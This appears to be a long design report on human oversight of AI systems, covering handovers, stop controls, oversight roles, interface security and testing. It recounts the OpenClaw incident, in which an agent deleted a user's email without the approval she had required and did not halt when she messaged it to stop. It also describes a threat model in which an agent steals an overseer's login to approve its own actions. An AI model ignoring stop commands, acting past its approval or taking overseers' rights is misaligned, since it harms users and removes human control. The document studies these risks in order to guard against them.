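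Researchers do not agree on how much time a driver should get to take over. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed amount of time suits all drivers and situations. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. The buffer shouldn't be too long, because a driver who sees no problem yet may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. This is plausible, but they describe the relationship between time and outcome only qualitatively, so a designer cannot use it to work out how long the buffer should be.

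UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, calls the car's request for the driver to take over a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop in a "minimum risk manoeuvre". This fallback is the important part for other AI systems, because it means safety does not depend on the driver responding in time.

Drivers' takeover times are a poor guide to office systems. A driver already knows how to steer and can see the road by looking up, while an employee who takes over a complaint has to read it first. Takeover time also ends when the driver begins to act, so it leaves out the last part of the time budget. A few seconds is probably far too short for most office systems.

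### What a handover request must contain

In the remote-driving example from the report by Langer and colleagues, a vehicle's request for help interrupts the overseer, who knows nothing yet about the vehicle's situation. The working group on autonomous driving wanted the request to give the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request, and the possible courses of action, perhaps as a short list to choose from.

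Within the time budget, the location and the reason save time on understanding, and the options save time on deciding. The last two rows of the table are additions that follow from the time budget and ISO's account of control transfer. The examples are illustrative.

| Content | Remote driving | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **What is asking** | Delivery van, no passengers | Refund agent, complaint about a sofa |
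| **Location** | Right lane of a two-lane street, with a map and live camera | Step 3 of 4: return checked, payment not sent |
| **Reason** | A fallen branch blocks the lane | The account differs from the one the customer paid from |
| **Possible courses of action** | Wait, turn back, cross the centre line, call a road crew | Pay the original account, ask the customer, refuse |
| **Time left, and what happens without an answer** | The van stays where it is; a bus is due in 4 minutes | The payment stays on hold; the customer expects an answer today |
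| **Who has control now** | The van, until the overseer confirms | The agent has paused; nobody has taken the case |

A list of options is quick to use, but it comes from the system that has just reached its limit. If the van has mistaken a person lying in the road for a branch, every option on the list could be wrong. The overseer needs the camera picture to check the reason, and a control for moving the vehicle to a safe state if none of the options fits. The group counted limited sensory information and staying aware from a distance among the main difficulties. Passengers in its example could only contact the overseer, but they can see and hear what is happening around the vehicle, so the request should also let the overseer call them.

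ISO points out that there can be uncertainty on both sides during a transfer of control. The system may have no signal that the overseer is ready, and the overseer may not know whether the system is still acting. The system should keep control, or stay in a safe state, until the overseer confirms the takeover. Handing control back to the system needs the same care. If an employee promises the customer a repair and then returns the complaint to the agent, the agent needs to be told about the promise before it continues, or it may carry on with the refund.

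### Why a stop button can fail

Sometimes the system cannot reach a safe state. The driving group asked whether a safe state exists for a vehicle at all, and whether someone can enforce it unconditionally. A car can usually pull over, but not in a tunnel without a hard shoulder. A state that is safe for the people inside the car can also be dangerous for others. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the county's transportation authority.

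The recruitment group found it hard to say what a safe state means for systems that do not work in real time. Suppose a hiring tool has wrongly rejected 300 applicants. Stopping the tool prevents further rejections but does not reverse those 300. A safe state might mean that no new rejections go out and the employer leaves the job unfilled until someone has reopened the old ones. One button could start all this, but only if someone has prepared the steps in advance.

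A stop also cannot halt actions that have already left the system. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, which documents an emergency stop phrase for an AI agent, lists network requests in progress among the feature's limitations. Similarly, tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* describes a motor-control library in which a stop command jumps ahead of all waiting commands, but a motor that has begun moving to a set position still completes the move. An agent that sends 500 emails in ten groups of 50, rather than in one request, could be stopped between groups. The shop could also hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue for a minute, so that a stop can still block them.

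An agent can start other agents or background programs, and these may keep running after the agent itself stops. An interface that shows only the main agent would then report a stop as complete when it is not. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct by chat, handles sub-agents well. Its stop command also ends any that the current session has started, and the reply states how many it stopped. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, however, users have to ask the agent to end background programs. This is awkward if they want to stop the agent because it is not following instructions.

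The command may also reach the agent only as text. A language model receives a typed "stop" in the same form as everything else it reads. Unless other software intercepts the word first, it is a request rather than a control, and the model may continue with its task.

### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted email from her personal inbox after she told it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent ran on a Mac mini and was already archiving old email from other accounts. She asked it to check her personal inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

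The large inbox filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can work with at once. OpenClaw then shortened the earlier text to make room, a step called compaction, and lost the instruction to wait. The agent continued with the main task and began deleting.

Yue was following this on her phone and messaged the agent to stop. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from screenshots she posted. None of these messages worked. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ran to the Mac mini, ended the processes there, and afterwards told the agent that nothing else had stopped it.

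The account rests on her own posts, and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raises the possibility that the incident was not real. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

The commands probably failed because they contained extra words. Another user told Yue that "stop" by itself would have ended the run, and PC Gamer noticed that she had never sent it alone. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a published code change, supports this explanation. Before the change, the software recognised only the command "/stop" and six words as orders to abort: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Each of the six had to be the whole message, so the software probably passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the agent as ordinary conversation.

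The developers responded quickly. Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added many more phrases, including all three of hers and some in other languages, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The software now also accepts phrases followed by punctuation, such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!".

A longer list helps, but people in a hurry will still write things that aren't on it. The list in the current FAQ doesn't include "stop deleting my email" or "wait", which was one of the original six words. By default, the agent receives any message that doesn't match the list as guidance the next time the model takes in new input. Exact matching makes sense because a user who writes "stop the newsletter from Monday" does not want to end the whole run. A button avoids the trade-off between missed and accidental commands because pressing it can mean only one thing. OpenClaw's web control page already had a stop button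 at the time, but Yue was typing in a chat.

The missing approval gate mattered as much as the failed stop. Her instruction to wait was also just text in the conversation. Afterwards, the agent added a rule to its memory file against changing email in bulk without approval. Tom's Hardware notes that this file survives compaction, so the rule is less likely to disappear, but the agent still has to read it and apply it correctly. If the agent had been able to read and label email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

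### Requirements for a stop that works

The overseer's command must take effect without the agent's cooperation. OpenClaw partly meets this requirement, because its slash commands go to a program called the gateway and not to the language model (OpenClaw, *Slash commands*). But a chat command cannot help if the gateway has crashed or the phone has lost its connection, so a second way to stop the agent should not depend on the same software. For email, the owner could revoke the agent's access at the mail service, which would block further deletions even if the agent was still running. For refunds, the payment software could refuse all requests from the agent's account.

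The order of steps matters when an agent works through several systems. For the refund agent, a stop could work as follows:

1. The payment and mail systems refuse new requests from the agent.
2. They hold everything from the agent that is still waiting to go out.
3. The software ends the agent, its sub-agents and its background programs.
4. The screen lists what has already left and what remains unfinished.

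Blocking access comes first because it protects customers even if ending the programs takes a minute or fails. This order is wrong for a system that has to keep acting to stay safe. A moving car, for example, needs access to its brakes, so its stop has to begin with the manoeuvre that brings it to a safe place.

Confirmation that the stop has worked should come from the systems the agent acts on. A useful message would be "No new payments since 14:32:07. Three of three sub-agents ended. Two refunds already at the bank." If the payment software doesn't respond, the screen should offer the second route immediately. In Yue's case, the only sign that her messages had failed was that emails kept disappearing.

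Finally, someone has to test the controls regularly under realistic conditions. Yue said her workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox before it failed on a real one. A small inbox would not fill the context window, so testing on one could not show how compaction affects an instruction. ISO says that testing should cover the transition to each target state. For the refund agent, that means stopping it during a payment, with sub-agents running, from every device an overseer might use, and measuring how long each stop takes. The time budget should allow for the slowest result.

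Sixty successful tests in a row give 95% confidence that a stop fails less than 5% of the time, by the approximation used earlier for error rates. At one test a week, this would take more than a year. The result applies only to the conditions tested. A new version of the agent, another connected service or a changed list of commands can break the stop, so it needs a new test after each of these changes, before the agent goes back to work.

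## Serving several roles from one interface

In most organisations, one person corrects individual outputs and another has the authority to take the system out of service. They need different information and controls, but they must be able to discuss the same fault. One interface can serve both only if its designer knows what each of them has to decide.

### Five roles

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers check individual outputs and correct or stop them before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers check whether the system meets legal and contractual obligations and can order changes if it doesn't. The table also includes the system's users and the people its decisions affect, who are not overseers but also need information and some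 means of acting.

| Role | Main question | Timescale | Level of detail | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | What should I do with this output? | Seconds to hours | One output, its reasons and the system's known limits | Use it, ignore it, report a problem |
| **Real-time overseer** | Is this output wrong, and can I still prevent the harm? | Seconds to hours | One case, with the original evidence | Correct, override, escalate |
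| **Systemic overseer** | Is the system failing more often, or for some groups? | Days to months | Rates by group, with the cases behind them | Restrict, suspend, retrain |
| **Compliance overseer** | Does its use meet the requirements? | Regular audits, and after incidents | Proof that people followed the rules, with sample cases | Demand evidence, order changes, suspend |
| **Affected person** | What happened to me, and how can I challenge it? | After the decision, sometimes years later | Their own case, in plain language | Ask for a review, complain |

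One person can have several roles. A radiologist who works with a scan-reading tool is both its user and its real-time overseer. In Gaube and colleagues' insulin-pump example, the patient is the real-time overseer, sometimes with a parent or a school nurse, and can override a suggested dose or turn the automation off. A designer therefore has to ask what each person decides, because a label such as "patient" does not determine which view that person needs.

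The paper's general definition of compliance oversight describes real-time monitoring, but its example of head scans relies on periodic audits and on reviews after serious incidents. Audits seem more realistic for most organisations, although software could immediately alert a compliance officer to a few clear breaches, such as use of the tool on a kind of scan it isn't approved for.

Users and affected people also supply evidence that overseers lack. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Motahhare Eslami describes how ordinary users investigate and document harmful algorithmic behaviour, and argues that formal audits often miss such harms, particularly those to marginalised communities. She presents WeAudit, a platform that helps users investigate and document these harms together. An oversight interface can use their reports if each one is attached to the case it concerns.

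### One head scan, five views

The head-scan tool described earlier can also move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. Suppose one night it gives a scan a 0.08 probability of bleeding and leaves the scan's position unchanged. The patient moved during the scan, a condition under which such tools perform poorly. The radiologist sees a small bleed in the blurred image, overrides the tool and calls a neurosurgeon.

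The hospital keeps one record of the scan, the tool's version and output, the radiologist's correction and the time of each step. The table shows what five people could see and do using that record. The staff roles and most of their powers come from Gaube and colleagues, but the patient's row does not.

| Person | What they see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist** | The scan, the tool's output, earlier scans, a warning that movement makes the tool less reliable | Correct the report, ignore or hide the tool's output, alert other doctors, flag the case |
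| **Senior radiologist** | The scan, both findings, and similar cases in which colleagues overrode the tool | Order a second reading, correct the report, suspend the tool for blurred scans |
| **Clinical safety officer** | Miss rates by scanner, software version and patient group; incident reports; cases without names | Investigate, restrict or suspend the tool throughout the hospital, ask the vendor to retrain it |
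| **Compliance officer** | Whether the hospital used the tool for its approved purpose and reported the miss; sample cases | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend the tool, inform the regulator |
| **Patient** | The finding, the fact that software also analysed the scan, the name of the responsible doctor | Ask questions, request a second reading, complain |

The paper gives the power to suspend the tool to the systemic layer as a whole, which includes senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers. Elsewhere, it describes a clinical lead suspending the tool. A hospital would have to be more precise about who holds this power, and the table shows one possible division.

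The safety officer's view is necessary because no single radiologist sees enough cases to notice when the tool gets worse. Suppose eight radiologists in a group of hospitals see 200 bleeds a month, and the tool normally misses 10% of them. After an update, it misses 30% of the bleeds on images from one scanner, which produces 40 of the 200. Each radiologist sees about five bleeds from that scanner and notices that the tool missed one or two. Even at the normal rate, a radiologist who sees five bleeds a month would see at least one miss in about 41% of months, so nobody has much reason to worry. The safety officer sees 12 misses out of 40 instead of the usual four, which would happen by chance in about one month in 2,600.

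However, the record contains only the misses a radiologist noticed. If the tool and the radiologist both overlook a bleed, the record shows them in agreement. The hospital may learn of the error only when the patient returns or complains, and complaints go to the compliance officer, not the safety officer. The hospital should therefore file complaints under the same case number as the scan, so that the safety officer can count these errors too.

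It is debatable whether the patient should also see the 0.08 figure. Most patients could not interpret it, and it might cause needless doubt about a correct diagnosis. But a patient whose doctor had trusted the tool and missed the bleed would have good reason to want it. A reasonable compromise is to leave the figure out of the standard letter and provide it on request, with an explanation.

### Views built from shared parts

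Researchers on explainable AI have studied who needs what information. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), Markus Langer and others distinguished five classes of stakeholder in a 2021 paper: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The obvious design would give each class its own screen.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against deriving people's needs from their roles. Doctors and patients can both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic tool's output, although they need different explanations. People in different roles also often want the same thing. A patient, a lawyer and a judge may all want to contest a decision, and an auditor may need details that designers usually reserve for developers. Needs also change as a person becomes familiar with a system.

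Their alternative separates what people know from what they want to achieve. Knowledge can be formal, instrumental (knowing how to use the tools) or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the social setting. Needs have three levels, with two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives, such as ensuring compliance or justifying an action, and five tasks:

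- assessing whether a particular prediction is reliable
- detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour
- finding out what information the model uses
- finding out how different factors influence its output
- understanding its strengths and limitations

One task can serve several objectives. A radiologist, for example, assesses a prediction's reliability to decide on treatment, and a patient's lawyer may assess it to contest that decision. Suresh and colleagues applied the framework to 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. They did not test whether an interface built on it works better. Their subject is explanation, so none of the five tasks involves stopping or correcting anything.

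For an oversight interface, this suggests building one component for each task and using roles to decide which components appear first. The list of conditions in which the head-scan tool is weak could appear as a short warning beside the radiologist's scan, as a table of error rates for the safety officer and as a sentence in the patient's letter. If the hospital discovers another weakness, it has to update only one list. Roles should still determine who may use each control, because not everyone who wants to stop a system has the authority to do so.

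Each view should draw on the same record instead of keeping its own copy. If the radiologist corrects the report but the safety officer's database still holds the earlier version, the two versions will differ on whether the tool missed a bleed. A correction should add an entry and leave the old one in place. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can alter and tools that replay an incident. The record should also preserve what each person's screen showed at the time, since it would be unfair to judge a radiologist by a warning that appeared only later.

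**Overview first, detail on request.** A systemic overseer cannot start with 200 individual scans, but an overview can hide the pattern they are looking for. Suppose the tool missed 12 of the 40 bleeds from the faulty scanner and 12 of the other 160. Its overall miss rate is 12%, and a rate that high would occur by chance in about one month in five. The overview should therefore show the groups that depart most from their usual rate as well as the total. It should use a strict threshold for marking them, because comparing 50 groups and marking every figure with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance would produce two or three false signals a month.

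People also need a way to check the overview. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), participants used a dashboard of published drug studies and generally found the overview clear, but its usefulness depended on their role, prior knowledge and the decision they faced. Before relying on it, they expected to compare a small sample of its contents with the original publications. In the hospital, each rate should link to the list of cases behind it, and each case should link to the scan.

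One participant in that study asked for personalised filters. These would help an overseer focus on relevant cases, but they could lead two people to quote different miss rates without realising that one of them had filtered out children. Each figure should show which filters apply, and anyone who shares a view should share its filters too.

Every case, software version and warning needs an identifier that is the same in every view. Otherwise, the radiologist may talk about "the blurred scan from Tuesday night" while the safety officer looks at "override 7 of 12", without either realizing that they mean the same event.

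**Escalation between roles.** A radiologist can correct one report but cannot repair the tool, so the interface should let them flag the problem to someone who can. The flag should include the case number, the suspected fault and what the radiologist has already done. The interface should then show who has accepted the flag, their deadline for a decision and what they decided. The decision is easy to leave out, but people who never hear back will probably stop sending flags.

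There is little direct evidence on interfaces that serve several roles. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports one of the closest tests. Researchers simulated conversations between patients and AI systems and displayed data on quality of care and risk in an interactive dashboard. People from four groups, including mental health professionals, AI engineers and policy experts, used it for data-analysis tasks. This is a reasonable way to test whether one display makes sense to people with different training. But the study assessed utility, usability and perceived value with simulated data, so it cannot show whether such a dashboard helps overseers prevent harm, or what happens when two of them disagree about what to do.

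### Privacy against detail

Giving overseers more access also exposes more of other people's information. The safety officer needs miss rates for groups of patients but not names, so their view can identify cases by number, with only the treating doctors able to see which patient each number refers to. Colleagues could still work out who a patient was if, for example, only one person over 90 had a head scan on Tuesday. The interface could hide figures for very small groups, but that would also hide errors that affect rare kinds of patient. Combining several months of data is often a better solution, although errors are then noticed later.

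The seminar group on technical challenges in the report by Langer and colleagues mentions "double-blind oversight" as a way to protect privacy. Apparently, this means that the overseer and the person concerned don't know each other's identity. That might suit someone who reviews conversations with a mental health chatbot. In the statistics course, however, anonymity kept the tutors from correcting what a student had read. An interface could solve this by letting the overseer send a message to a case number and delivering it without revealing a name. A safety officer who discovers a missed bleed needs a quick way to have the treating doctors contact the patient.

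Checks for discrimination need sensitive data. In a hiring example by Gaube and colleagues, applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and an evaluation module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A technician who watches for this needs scores by first language, but a hiring manager who handles single applicants needs only a warning about transcription errors. Gaube and colleagues also advise hiring managers to listen for accents and dialects that may confuse the software. That could help an individual applicant, but it also draws the manager's attention to a characteristic that should play no part in the decision.

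### Responsibility that nobody takes

A more serious problem in the hiring example is the risk that responsibility will become diffuse between two designated overseers, which Gaube and colleagues found when they wrote down the roles. The manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently. The technician monitors benchmarks and fairness measures and can stop the evaluation module. The compliance officer judges whether reported problems are matters of fairness and can also stop the module.

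The technician and the compliance officer are the most likely pair to leave a problem to each other. Suppose the average score of applicants whose first language is not English falls by ten points. Either of them could stop the module. But the technician, who notices the drop, considers fairness a question for the compliance officer, and the compliance officer waits for the technician to confirm that the software is at fault.

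Adding a second overseer can make oversight worse if each person expects the other to act. Suppose one person with sole responsibility would act on 90% of serious warnings. If two people share the duty and each independently acts on a proportion x, at least one of them acts on 1 − (1 − x)² of the warnings, which is less than 90% when x is below about 68%. If each acts on only half the warnings, together they act on 75%.

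The interface can prevent much of this by giving every warning one owner, whose name both people can see. For the falling scores, it might show "Technician to decide by 15:00, then compliance officer". If the technician has not responded by then, the compliance officer receives an alert and becomes responsible. The compliance officer is therefore a backup, unlike the second reviewer of a biometric identification.

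Responsibility for a warning should also rest with someone who has the authority to act on it. The hiring manager cannot stop the module, so a warning about a whole group of applicants should reach someone who can.

### When two roles give contradictory commands

People in different roles can also give conflicting commands. A safety officer may suspend the head-scan tool while a senior radiologist wants to keep it on because the night shift is short-staffed. If the software always follows the latest command, the two could keep switching the tool on and off, and the radiologists on duty would not know whether it was working.

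Two principles settle most of these conflicts. The person responsible for a case makes the decisions about it. For the system as a whole, the more restrictive command applies until someone with the authority to lift it has reviewed the reasons for it. The second principle favors restriction because an unnecessary pause usually wastes time, whereas an unsafe system that keeps running may cause irreversible harm. The table applies both principles to the nine controls described earlier. It is a proposal for the head-scan tool, and another system would need a different division of powers.

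| Control | Who may use it | Which command takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotate** | Everyone, including the patient | All notes stay in the record |
| **Correct one output** | Reporting radiologist; senior radiologist on review | The senior radiologist's, with the earlier version still visible |
| **Undo** | Whoever made the change; senior radiologist | The senior radiologist's |
| **Redirect** (change the order of scans) | Radiologist on duty; senior radiologist for the standing order | The radiologist on duty, for patients who are waiting now |
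| **Narrow permissions** (exclude a kind of scan) | Senior radiologist; safety officer | The narrowest limit |
| **Pause** | Radiologist, on their own screen; senior radiologist and safety officer, for everyone | A pause outranks an instruction to continue |
| **Hand over** | The two radiologists concerned | The first keeps the case until the second confirms |
| **Stop** | Senior radiologist; safety officer; compliance officer | A stop outranks everything except withdrawal |
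| **Withdraw from service** | Safety officer; compliance officer; regulator | Withdrawal outranks a restart, and only the regulator can lift its own |

Restarting the tool after a stop should require the agreement of the role that ordered the stop, or a named deputy, so that a colleague facing a busy night cannot cancel it alone. All five views should show that the tool is off, and the staff views should also show who stopped it, why, and who can restart it. Radiologists need this information most urgently because, if they think the tool is still moving suspicious scans to the top of the list, they may leave an urgent scan waiting at the bottom.

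The restrictive principle fails where stopping is dangerous. In the air traffic control example by Gaube and colleagues, software predicts collisions and recommends new flight paths, and both controllers and their supervisors may override it or switch off a faulty function. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between the two as a risk. Aircraft cannot wait in the air while people settle a disagreement, so a command to stop has to switch operations to the backup system or to manual work. The controller should have the final say on aircraft in their own sector, because they are talking to the pilots. The supervisor should decide whether to merge or split sectors and whether to turn off a function for everyone, but should warn the controllers before the change takes effect.

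### One interface or several tools

The human-factors group in the report by Langer and colleagues suggested that interfaces and tools should differ between oversight roles. It was particularly concerned with people such as auditors, who do not oversee the system while it runs. An auditor may spend a week on a hundred old cases and need to search, sample and export them, while a radiologist has a few minutes for one scan and should not have to look past an auditor's menus. Having separate tools also means that when one program crashes, the radiologist, the safety officer and the compliance officer do not all lose their view of the AI system at once.

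Separate interfaces also make it easier for compliance officers to stay independent. If the department they inspect also runs the dashboard, that department can choose which figures to calculate and which cases to leave out. A single interface may be impossible where several organisations are involved. Hospitals, for example, sometimes send their night-time scans to outside providers, who may use a different AI system.

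Separate programs for each role, however, scatter cues across several systems, which makes the cues less useful. Roles also overlap too much to divide cleanly. A radiologist who uses, oversees and reports on the same AI tool would need three programs. Separate programs also tend to acquire different definitions. If the safety officer's program counts an override as a miss and the compliance officer's program counts only confirmed injuries, the two officers will disagree about the numbers. Gaube and colleagues warn that automation in air traffic control can disrupt the division of labour if its design does not account for how people coordinate through shared objects, such as the strips that represent individual flights.

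The stronger arguments for a shared system concern the record, and those for separate ones mostly concern the screen, so together they favour one record with common identifiers and definitions, and different screens for roles whose work differs greatly. Real-time and systemic overseers can usually share a program with two views, since a safety officer often has to open individual cases. Compliance officers should have their own way to read the record directly and calculate figures from it. Outside providers can keep their own software if it writes to the record in the agreed format. The drug-evidence study offers some support for this flexibility, because participants wanted either enough functions in the dashboard or an easy way to move its contents into the tools they already used.

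### Protecting the interface

An interface that can stop an AI system, correct its outputs and open confidential records is an attractive target. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines oversight as an attack surface, meaning all the points at which someone could try to enter or exploit a system. It represents oversight as an IT application and looks for threats in six standard categories, such as false identity, tampering and denial of access. Most of its authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often such attacks happen.

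Its most useful idea is that an attacker can target any of the four conditions for an effective overseer. Altering data can deprive the overseer of epistemic access, and blocking the connection to the AI system removes their causal power. Using a stolen account or threatening the overseer undermines their self-control, and bribing them corrupts their intentions. In the last two cases, the interface may look normal because every command comes from a valid account.

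The model has five levels of rights. External advisers have none within the system, users have the minimum they need, and the AI system has enough to do its task. Overseers rank above the AI system so that they can intervene, and their superiors rank highest. The order matters particularly for AI agents. Ditz and colleagues consider that an agent might obtain an overseer's login and approve its own actions, or gain enough rights to cancel an intervention. The AI system should therefore have no access to overseers' accounts or to the settings that grant rights, just as it must not be able to edit the log.

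Placing superiors at the top is realistic but risky, because a hospital director under pressure to shorten waiting times could restart a tool that the safety officer had stopped. A safer design would let superiors stop the system but require the usual second person for a restart, and would record their commands in the same log as everyone else's.

Role-based views help with security only if the software behind them enforces the same limits. If the patient's screen hides the stop button, the server must also refuse a stop command sent from a patient's account. The rights to see a case, to command the system and to change other people's rights should be separate, so that a single stolen account cannot do all three. The log should also record who opened a case, because someone can misuse confidential information without changing anything.

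The precedence rules introduce a security weakness. If a stop outranks almost everything, anyone who takes over one account can shut the system down. This is probably acceptable for the head-scan tool, since radiologists can read scans without it and the hospital can disable the account. The same rule would be dangerous in air traffic control, where a command to shut down a function for everyone should need confirmation from a second person on a separate device.

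Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, monitoring for intruders, protection against floods of network traffic, openness about the system's components, and regular simulated attacks. They call this a minimum, because each system has its own weaknesses. They also recommend training overseers to recognise manipulation and giving them a safe way to report threats or bribes. Reports should go to someone outside the overseer's chain of command, since the pressure may come from a superior.

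## Testing whether the interface makes oversight work

A stop control can pass every technical test and still do little good if the overseer doesn't notice when to use it. To find out whether an interface makes oversight work, testers have to give overseers faults to find and compare the remaining harm with the harm that would have occurred without the overseers.

### What to measure

In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, an evaluation working group proposed measures for the organisation, the overseers, the AI system and the tools that support oversight. These measures include costs, cognitive load and the system's performance with and without oversight. Six measures cover most of what matters for the refund shop.

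The share of faults detected is the proportion of wrong refunds that reviewers recognise. Wrongful overrides are correct refunds that reviewers refuse or change. The shop has to measure both, because a reviewer who refuses every refund detects every fault but also refuses every correct refund.

Time to intervene covers every step in the time budget. The tester should record the average time and how many responses take longer than the time to harm.

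Situation awareness is harder to observe. Endsley, who described its three levels, also developed a way to measure it. The tester freezes a simulation at a random moment, hides the screen and asks the overseer questions. For a pending refund, the questions could be which account will receive the money, whether the customer paid from that account, and what will happen at 16:00 if nobody acts. The tester compares the answers with the simulation's records. The method partly tests memory, so the questions should cover things an overseer needs to keep in mind, not details they can look up in two seconds, such as an order number.

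Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire, such as NASA's Task Load Index, which asks about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. A low score isn't always good, because it can mean the overseer has too little to do.

The last measure, harm with and without the overseer, is the most important because oversight can itself introduce errors and bias, as Gaube and colleagues warn. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds of 500 euros, gets 10 of them wrong, and each error costs the full amount. Without a reviewer, the shop loses 5,000 euros. A reviewer who stops 70% of the errors reduces that loss to 1,500 euros. The reviews cost 1,000 euros, and wrongly refusing 2% of the correct refunds, at 10 euros each, costs about 200 more. The shop then loses about 2,700 euros in total, so it is better off with the reviewer. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6%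 of the errors, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the total would be about 5,500 euros, and the shop would be better off without one.

For small refunds, the shop can make this comparison directly by sending a random half of them to a reviewer. For large ones, it can replay past cases in a copy of the payment software, where a mistake costs nothing.

### Planting faults

In live work, an error that both the reviewer and the customer overlook never enters the statistics. Planted faults avoid this problem because the tester knows where they are. A test for the refund agent could work as follows:

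1. The tester builds faulty cases from the agent's real past mistakes, including the explanations it gave for them.
2. The tester mixes these with correct cases, some of which look suspicious.
3. The payment software recognises every test case and never pays it.
4. The software records whether the reviewer opened the case, recognised the fault and stopped the payment.
5. The reviewer learns the result afterwards.

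Real mistakes make better test cases than faults invented by a tester, which are likely to be too obvious. Recording each step of a reviewer's work separately shows what to repair. For example, if reviewers never open the faulty cases, a clearer explanation on the case screen will not help them.

Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate if reviewers catch 70% of the planted faults (a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions). It also shows the break-even refund at each end of the interval, assuming an error rate of 1% and a review cost of 1 euro.

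| Planted faults | Caught | True catch rate could be | Break-even refund could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% | 112–252 euros |
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% | 117–208 euros |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% | 124–178 euros |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% | 128–166 euros |
| 300 | 210 | 65–75% | 134–155 euros |

A test with only ten faults is nearly useless, because either a poor reviewer or a very good one could produce the same result. About 100 faults are enough to set a sensible refund limit, and 300 improve it only a little. If the same test includes 400 correct refunds and reviewers refuse 8 of them, the true rate of wrongful overrides is probably between 1% and 4%.

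Comparing two interfaces takes more faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, the shop would need about 290 faults for each version. Showing that reviewers rarely miss a dangerous fault takes fewer. As with tests of a stop control, 60 successes in a row are enough to show a rate above 95%, but a single miss raises the number needed to 93.

These figures assume that each fault is an independent trial, but a careless reviewer will miss many of them. If five reviewers see 20 faults each and the correlation between results from the same reviewer is 0.1, the 100 faults provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. If 20 reviewers see five faults each, the equivalent is about 71. A test should therefore include as many people as possible. Twenty faults per person are too few to rank individual reviewers, so the shop should not use the scores to punish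 anyone.

The proportion of faulty cases also affects the catch rate. At the agent's real error rate of 1%, a test with 100 faults would need 10,000 cases, or about 330 hours at two minutes per case. If a fifth of the cases were faulty, 500 cases and about 17 hours would be enough. But reviewers would soon expect faults and look harder than they do at work, so this shorter test is better for comparing two designs than for estimating the catch rate in daily use.

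To measure the daily catch rate, the shop can plant faults in the live queue. In a queue of 200 large refunds a week, two planted faults a week would only double the number of errors and would provide about 100 test cases a year. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. AESIA restricts planted errors to test environments, which makes sense for insulin doses. In the refund shop, live planting is acceptable, but only if the payment software blocks the test cases even when a reviewer approves them. Employees should also know that planted cases exist, though not when they will appear.

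### How experts approach the task

Observing people as they oversee a system can help explain why they miss faults, which a catch rate doesn't. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed how experts oversee a system that does their former job. In four workshops, 12 people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience, oversaw an AI system that had graded 41 student answers to each of two exercises. They worked in groups of three and had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

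Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the system's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some of them felt useless. On reflection, they preferred to check only some answers, such as those given no points or full points, unusual ones, or those from students who had narrowly failed. They also considered choosing the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check.

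Faas and colleagues derived four user requirements from these discussions. Overseers want to understand their role and responsibilities, understand the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. The researchers combined these requirements with SMART, a work psychology model of five characteristics of good work, to produce twelve design considerations.

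| Characteristic of the work | What the designer should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| **Stimulating** | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline grades |
| **Mastery** | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | The system's average certainty for each exercise |
| **Autonomous** | Choice of when to work; choice of method | Sorting and grouping answers |
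| **Relational** | Relationship to colleagues, to the people affected, and to the AI | A board for sharing odd answers |
| **Tolerable** | Manageable demands; clear division of work between person and AI | No "accept" button for single answers |

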